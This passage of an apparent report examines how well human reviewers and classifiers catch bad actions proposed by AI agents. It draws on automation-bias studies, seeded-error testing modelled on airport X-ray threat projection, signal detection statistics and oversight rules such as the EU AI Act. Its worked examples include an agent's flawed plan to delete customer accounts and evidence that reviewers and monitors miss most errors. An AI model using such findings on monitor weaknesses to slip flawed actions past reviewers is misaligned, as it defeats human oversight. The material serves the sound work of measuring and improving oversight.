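If the reviewer has no expectation of their own, an obvious remedy is to have them work out an answer before they see the machine's. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested this in *Weasel* with nine members of the US Air Force and nine of the Army. Weasel is a planning program that lists the ways an enemy could arrange its units, given the terrain, intelligence reports and some rules about the enemy's behaviour. Military planners use such lists to prepare for what the enemy might do.

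Each participant worked on three scenarios, using a different method for each. With one method, they drafted a list by hand and then chose between it and Weasel's. With another, they drafted a list and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. With the third, they saw Weasel's list before making their own. In one scenario, Weasel's list had a serious gap: it left out the arrangements in which the enemy protected every approach.

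Five people repeated this omission when they had Weasel's help, and only one made it when working by hand. The paper also gives the total as three, so the count is uncertain. Four of the five had drafted their own list first. Hayes and colleagues conclude that drafting first did not provide the protection they were looking for.

The result is weaker than it appears, because two of the three methods required a draft. If the methods were evenly spread over the scenarios, 12 people drafted first on the flawed scenario and six did not. Four out of 12 and one out of six are too few to show whether drafting helps, harms or makes no difference. One of the methods also forced people to accept or reject Weasel's whole list, so someone who had included the missing arrangements but thought Weasel's list better overall would have had to give them up.

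Hayes and colleagues expected a benefit because they understood the flight-planning research to have found one. But those experiments compared the same three versions of the aid, and no version withheld a suggestion until the pilot had finished a plan. The sketching pilots received no suggestion, and those in the constraints group could request one immediately. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the effect of seeing a suggestion, but only indirect evidence about the effect of its timing.

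Drafting also takes time, and an engineer who drafts every plan does much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. On the account job, twenty minutes of drafting costs $30 at the engineer's hourly rate. A company that deletes accounts permanently expects to lose $386 a plan without review, so each percentage point added to the catch rate is worth a little under $4, and drafting pays for itself only if it raises the catch rate by about eight points. If the agent deactivates accounts instead, the expected loss is only $53, and drafting would have to add 57 points, which is impossible for a reviewer who already catches 60 per cent.

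In a shorter version, the engineer would write down only what the result should look like. Before showing the list, the gate could prompt the engineer for the expected number of accounts and the kinds that must not be on it. Answering "about 200, no paying customers" takes half a minute and costs 75 cents. The number wouldn't expose the error, since 212 is about 200, but the rule about paying customers would, and software can check the list against it. The mismatch would appear even if the engineer believed the agent's explanation. Neither the flight experiment nor the Weasel study tested this, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown.

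### More options and more information

Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them and may ask what happens if the forecast is wrong. They did not test the idea, and they warn that people may fixate on the options offered and overlook a better one.

The Weasel study gives some support to that warning. In the flawed scenario, the program offered four arrangements that all left out the same thing. An agent would make a similar mistake if it offered the engineer three filters that were all based on the email address. The options need to rest on different evidence. The agent could make one list from addresses, another from the staff field and a third from payment records, and show only the accounts on which the lists disagree. The bakery would be among them because its address matches the filter but its payments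 show that it is a customer.

The flight experiment also tested "what if" tools, but it had no comparison group without them. Every version let pilots try a different route and see the effect on fuel and arrival time, and two versions also let them change the limits on turbulence and rain. The pilots who explored alternatives and still accepted the poor route had used these tools. But the route search had no setting for an inaccurate forecast, which was the possibility that mattered. Some of the pilots who sketched routes allowed for this by drawing a wider one.

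On the account job, a tool that lets the engineer change the cut-off from 365 days to 500 would also fail to address the underlying problem. It would take the bakery, which last logged in fourteen months ago, off the list, but leave on it any customer who had been away for more than 500 days. It would be more useful to ask "What if some addresses containing 'test' belong to customers?", but someone has to suspect the assumption first.

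Showing assumptions is meant to raise that suspicion, and participants in both studies were told some of the program's assumptions. The experimenter told pilots in the automatic group that the computer had looked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation. This was accurate but left out the assumption that the forecast was certain. In the Weasel study, participants received a page listing the program's fixed rules, and some still repeated its omission. Since everyone had the page, the study can't show whether more people would have repeated the omission without it. Hayes and colleagues leave open whether displaying such rules helps users recognise the program's limits.

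The flight case suggests that a plan should show the reviewer what must be true for it to be safe. A list of the settings the agent was given is easy to produce but doesn't provide this. For step 5, "cut-off: 365 days" is a setting, while "Every address containing 'test' belongs to us" is a condition that the engineer can recognise as false. A reviewer may still accept a false condition after reading it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, an interface that marked requirements as met left people more confident in the errors they missed.

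### Making the reviewer stop and think

A company can also require reviewers to reflect before they accept a plan. The sketching version of the flight planner did this by making pilots choose each leg, which led them to look at the part of the map where the forecast mattered, whereas a countdown on the approve button only adds time.

A gate could copy this at one step of a plan. At step 5, it might show the search for "test" beside a search of the staff field, with the number of accounts and active subscriptions each would select, and ask the engineer to choose. The engineer would then have to compare the two before approving the agent's filter. This is only a design idea based on how the pilots reasoned, and it works only if somebody knows in advance to examine step 5.

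Sketching took effort and didn't always produce good plans. In the third case, two sketching pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, because he picked one navigation point at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too later said the western route was clearly better. An engineer who approves each step separately could make the same mistake, since every step may look like the best continuation of the last.

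People may also resist this kind of extra work, because many use an agent to avoid it. Layton and colleagues report enthusiastic comments about the planning aid but don't separate them by version. One pilot praised the aid by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility." A company that adds questions before approval should expect some reviewers to look for a way to skip them.

Layton and colleagues also suggest changing the proposal by having the computer either warn when a route may be too close to a developing problem or withhold such routes. This approach requires the least from the reviewer. A rule in the gate against deleting active subscriptions has the same advantage, since it works regardless of what the engineer believes. But the designer has to anticipate the danger, and the flight planner's designers overlooked one in a case they wrote themselves.

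### What people lose without a proposal

Keeping the machine's proposal from people who have to judge the same problem can lead to worse decisions, as the second flight case shows. Storms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, and the southern storm looked smaller. Four of the ten sketching pilots, who saw no proposal, went south into headwinds, which took eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel than going north. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds on the map.

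In the constraints group, only three of the ten pilots looked at the winds, yet nine flew north. The computer had already accounted for the wind. The pilots' willingness to accept its route protected them from their own oversight here, though the same willingness did harm in the third case. In that case, one pilot in the sketching group also chose a poor route, flying around the entire storm to the east and using 24 per cent more fuel than on the better western route.

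Judging by the average across the cases, an airline concerned about fuel would probably give its pilots the computer's suggestions. But the errors the suggestions prevented were small, and the one they encouraged could have put an aircraft between two severe storms. An airline could reasonably accept some wasted fuel to avoid that. The experiment doesn't show how much, because four cases chosen by researchers can't establish how often a computer's route is dangerous in ordinary flying.

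The Weasel study also found a benefit on average. Two evaluators with Army experience scored each list from 1 to 10, and the lists made with Weasel's help scored significantly higher overall. The 13 less experienced participants gained the most and nearly matched the five experts. Even in the flawed scenario, the average score was slightly higher with help, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route, since a planner can add to a list.

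The experts' scores did not change significantly. If the counts are right, three of the study's five experts repeated Weasel's omission, compared with two of the 13 other participants. These numbers are very small, but they don't support the idea that experience protects a reviewer from being misled by a plausible proposal.

A company can't withhold an agent's plan from the person who has to judge it, but it can decide what that person does before seeing it. If an engineer doesn't know the job well, seeing the plan immediately may supply facts they would have missed, as the computer's route did for pilots who hadn't checked the winds. If the plan involves a permanent deletion in a database the engineer knows well, they can use that knowledge to list the accounts that must be kept before they see the plan, which takes only half a minute.

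## Measuring whether a review step works

A company can find out whether its review step works, but not from the approval rate alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are bad. One engineer reads them all and refuses those 30. Another refuses 30 at random and, on average, stops about one bad proposal. Both engineers approve 97 per cent of the proposals, the same rate as Claude Code's users.

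To tell the two engineers apart, the company has to know which proposals were bad. It can then measure five things.

| Measure | How to work it out |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Bad proposals the reviewer stopped or repaired, out of all bad proposals |
| False refusals | Sound proposals the reviewer rejected, out of all sound proposals |
| Harmful corrections | Sound proposals the reviewer's edit made worse, out of all sound proposals |
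| Time per decision | Time from the proposal's appearance to the answer, with any wait in the queue counted separately |
| Final outcome | Jobs that ended right, compared with similar jobs run without the review |

A repair should count as a catch only if the repaired plan works. For this reason, *Looks Fine to Me* tracked whether participants moved from surface checks to checks relevant to the task, then found the defect and fixed it. Participants readily noticed visible failures in the coding agent's work, but they often felt highly confident while missing hidden defects. A company therefore can't use its reviewers' confidence, or the number of checks they run, in place of the catch rate.

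Review time means little unless the outcome is measured too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent. The first therefore needed about a third more review, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown.

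Canale and Soulis rank their AI supervisors by a single score, net damage prevented. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 27.5, too close to rank one above the other. But the same supervisors would prevent much less damage where fewer runs are heading for failure. A company that records the catch rate and the false refusals separately can recalculate the total when its agent improves.

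The catch rate is the hardest of these to get from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many bad proposals reviewers missed. If the engineer wrongly approved deleting the bakery's account last month and the bakery hasn't tried to log in since, the records show a normal approval.

### Planting errors on purpose

To get around this, the company can plant a known number of bad actions among the real proposals and see whether the reviewer catches them. These are called seeded errors, and the company does not run them.

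For years, airports have used threat image projection to test the security officers who screen bags. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer presses a button to report it, the machine immediately shows that it was a test. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales find it in a 1964 remark by Broadbent about industrial inspectors and people who monitor radar.

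A company that wants to copy the method should start with mistakes its own agent has made, including those that reviewers corrected. It can take a real proposal and change one thing, such as by putting the search for "test" back into step 5 or adding a paying customer to the list at step 7. An obvious mistake, such as a command that wipes the whole disk, mostly tests whether reviewers read the prompt at all.

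The fake threats that airports project into X-ray images to test screeners don't always look realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from a European airport. About one projected threat in six looked artificial, such as a bomb lying askew in a tray where everything else was lined up. Leaving out the misaligned objects would have raised the miss rate only from 11.7 to about 12.8 per cent. Uncluttered bags had a larger effect, and leaving them out lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points. The equivalent mistake for the account job would be to plant a customer on a list of 12 accounts when real lists have 212.

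The gate must also prevent seeded actions from running. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the vendor changed only the text on the screen. Corrections need more care than approvals because a reviewer may rewrite a planted filter. The gate should save that edit for scoring but not send it to the agent, whose actual plan never contained the error. It should then show the reviewer the real proposal for a new decision, just as airport screeners examine a bag again without the projected image.

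Planted errors should appear at random times, with a record of how many prompts the reviewer saw before each one. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, a study of projected images found that detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. A company that plants all its errors first thing in the morning would miss such a decline. Every reviewer should get both early and late ones so that fast readers don't distort the comparison.

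Planting too many errors raises the catch rate that the company is trying to measure. If one real proposal in 1,000 is bad and the company plants errors in another 2 per cent, reviewers see about 21 times as many bad proposals, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Airports add fake threats to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. The higher catch rate is a real benefit while the planting continues, but a company that tests for a month and then stops will overestimate how well its reviewers do afterwards.

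To be fair to reviewers, the company must tell them that it tests them, what it records and what happens if they score poorly, but it needn't say when a test is coming. Airport baggage screeners know they are tested, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold. Immediate feedback helps people learn, but a screener who is told that no test image was projected may wrongly assume the bag is safe. An engineer reviewing a list of accounts could make the same mistake.

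### Whether planted errors work

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners had seen over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item.

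Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than on the projected images. Seeded errors can therefore show which reviewers are better, or whether a new display helps, but they probably overstate how many real errors people catch.

The evidence that planting errors makes reviewers better is weaker. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a more direct experiment with newly trained screeners. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. The screeners found a larger share of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. This supports short practice sessions with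 many known errors, though it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

### How many tests are enough

Anthropic's testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved that result. If the study were repeated many times, 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For a share *p* in *n* tests, the usual approximation is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives about 11.5 to 15.6 per cent.

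This interval accounts only for chance, not for the differences between a study and real work. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had already answered 50 prompts, so readers can't calculate an interval for that group's 5 per cent catch rate.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses errors. Suppose an engineer catches all 30 seeded errors in a trial. Someone who misses one error in ten would still get a perfect score about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰), so the trial can't quite rule out a miss rate near 10 per cent. In general, after *n* tests without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 tests without a miss. An engineer who reviews 100 prompts a day, two of them seeded, would need 150 working days to complete that many.

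A team of ten would collect 300 answers in 15 days, but the result would measure the team as a whole, so one person who approves everything could go unnoticed among nine who read carefully. Answers from the same person also tend to be similar, so 300 answers from ten people give the company less information than 300 answers from 300 people.

Judging individuals takes far more data. In psychology, a test's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability becomes *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images weren't too easy, and the formula predicts 0.82 for twice as many.

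They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the person tested. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. At two seeded errors a day, that many tests would take about five months of work. An engineer's score after 30 tests mostly reflects luck, so it is a poor basis for sending them to retraining.

Testing a change to the review step also requires a large sample. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 seeded errors with the old display and 26 of 40 with a new one, the catch rate has risen from 50 to 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 36. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 15 points, the company needs about 170 seeded errors per display.

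### Telling good judgement from suspicion

A reviewer can raise the catch rate to 100 per cent by refusing everything. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's tendency to refuse from their ability to tell good proposals from bad. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems for signs that something is wrong.

In signal detection theory, every proposal looks suspicious to some degree. Bad proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer refuses everything above a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the cut-off. A reviewer who becomes stricter catches more errors but also refuses more sound proposals, and *d*′ stays the same. Raising *d*′ takes better evidence, such as a list sorted by recent payments,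 or more knowledge.

*d*′ is the catch rate minus the false refusal rate, after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. For example, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent lies at −1.10 and a refusal rate of 3 per cent at −1.88, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.8. This result only illustrates the calculation and does not measure any one group's performance, because the two rates come from different populations. The 13.6 per cent comes from the testers, while the 3 per cent is how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts in their own work, and some of those refusals were surely right.

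A reviewer with sensitivity (*d*′) this low would have to refuse about 22 per cent of the harmless commands to catch half of the dangerous ones.

Such a reviewer may even be right to approve nearly everything. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is bad, a missed error costs $5,000 and a false refusal costs $15. With the best available cut-off, the reviewer catches about 16 per cent of the bad proposals and refuses about 4 per cent of the sound ones, close to the rates in the illustration. After subtracting the cost of false refusals, each review saves about 23 cents on average, enough to pay for nine seconds of an engineer's time. Telling the reviewer to be more careful won't help much unless the company also provides better information about each proposal.

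People mostly become less willing to object when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they then find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects in each image, so less willingness to object doesn't fully explain the change.

The calculation can describe an actual review step when both rates come from the same set of actions, as they do in Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode. The classifier blocked 29.7 per cent of bad actions and 31.9 per cent of acceptable ones, which gives a *d*′ of about −0.06, so it couldn't tell the two apart on those tasks. The 29.7 per cent figure alone might have made it look like a weak but useful check.

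### Comparing a person, a classifier and both

A company choosing between a human reviewer, a classifier and a combination of the two should test all three on the same actions. Otherwise, the option tested on the errors that are easiest to catch will look best.

In their X-ray study, Riz à Porta and colleagues used each image twice, once with the threat and once without, and never showed both versions to the same screener. A company could adapt this good design by preparing a sound and a spoiled version of each of 200 proposals and randomly assigning reviewers to work alone or with the classifier's verdict on the screen. The classifier would also judge every version by itself. The company could then measure the catch rate on the spoiled versions, and false refusals and harmful corrections on the sound ones.

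Reviewers might also score well by judging the agent instead of the plan. Canale and Soulis checked for this in their AI supervisors by including successful runs from weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms in 5 of 59 cases (8 per cent) with the weaker agents and in 16 of 90 (18 per cent) with the strongest one. If they had simply distrusted weak agents, they would have interrupted the weaker agents' successful runs most. To check human reviewers for this, the company could include some flawless plans from an agent with a bad reputation.

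Multiplying the miss rates of two review steps can underestimate how many dangerous commands both miss, so the combined test is still needed. In Anthropic's study, the testers missed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0 per cent. Both missed 110 commands, compared with the roughly 100 (9.5 per cent) expected if their misses were independent.

The total difference is small because the testers caught so little. But they were weakest where the classifier needed help. They refused only 5.2 per cent of the commands it let through, compared with 14.6 per cent of those it blocked, a gap too large to put down to chance.

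Assuming that two checks make independent errors is a more serious mistake when the reviewers are better. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if both miss the same cases. This overlap is likely when both rely on the same evidence. If an engineer and a classifier both read "Delete inactive test accounts" and neither sees the list of accounts, the second check adds very little.

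Counting the overlap still doesn't test how well reviewers and the classifier work together, because people behave differently when they know what the classifier decided. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) describes the cry-wolf effect, in which operators who meet many false alarms start to ignore them. Reviewers may also trust the classifier too much and skim whatever it has cleared. The company can measure these effects only by having people work with the classifier.

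A review step's catch rate holds only for the arrangement tested. Zhu and Cai (2026) make a similar argument about an agent's performance in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, attributing it to the whole configuration: the model, the software around it, the environment, and the user or institution that gives it authority. A new model may make different mistakes, and a redesigned prompt may hide an error that the old one showed, so either change calls for a new test with seeded errors.

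### What the rules ask for

The main oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, Article 14, applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It probably doesn't cover an agent that deletes test accounts. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

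The start dates for the high-risk duties have moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 sets no catch rate, so a company could supply every control it lists without knowing whether its reviewers stop anything. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The button needs testing too. The company could run the plan on a copy of the database, press the button halfway through step 7, and count how many more accounts the agent deletes.

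*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 puts the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, who builds the system. However, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of the bias, including workload and motivation. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, but the awareness duty doesn't apply to it. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that awareness may not achieve much anyway.

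*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter standard, under which a person can oversee effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For the account job, this would mean that "reject" actually holds the deletion, that the list is on the screen, that the engineer is in a fit state to read it, and that they want to find errors. An engineer whose boss rewards fast approvals may not want to find them. A seeded error tests all four requirements together, so the company can learn from a low catch rate that something is wrong, but not which requirement failed.

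The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk ask financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risks and their use of AI, according to Pan's commentary in The Business Times. Another framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detailed guidance on how a bank can authorise an agent's actions, record them and refer them to a person. Pan wants banks to gather evidence on where human reviewers catch material problems and where they only add delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may have to remain for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

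### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong thing

Ben Green would distrust a checkpoint kept on those grounds. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they fail in two ways. First, people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. Second, the policies legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check makes a government more willing to adopt an algorithm it shouldn't use at all. When the algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the official who approved its output instead of on those who chose the algorithm.

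*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone.

Green would still let governments use human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human check works before relying on it. He then wants the public to be able to review that justification and evidence.

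One reply to Green is that the evidence on human oversight is less bleak than he suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the findings mixed and notes that, for some tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person had to choose from a set the system proposed. It takes this as a reason to work out when oversight is effective. But it also supports Green by pointing out that many organisations adopt AI because it is supposed to decide better than their experts, and it isn't obvious how those experts would then recognise its errors.

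Reviewers can check much of an agent's work at the time, unlike a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend. The engineer, for example, can check whether Greatest Loaf pays for its subscription. Because the right answer is known, a company can plant errors of this kind in the agent's plans and count how many its reviewers catch.

Accountability is a weaker reply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which places responsibility for a system's behaviour with a person who understood it and could influence it. An approval log always records who approved an action, but 910 of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and many of them probably didn't understand what they were approving. Green objects to holding such people responsible.

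Testing reviewers with seeded errors provides the evidence he demands about the human check, and a low catch rate gives a company grounds to stop relying on that check. But he also demands that somebody justify the system itself, which this test can't do. A bank could show that its reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors in an agent's loan refusals, yet its lending policy could be unfair even when the agent follows it perfectly.
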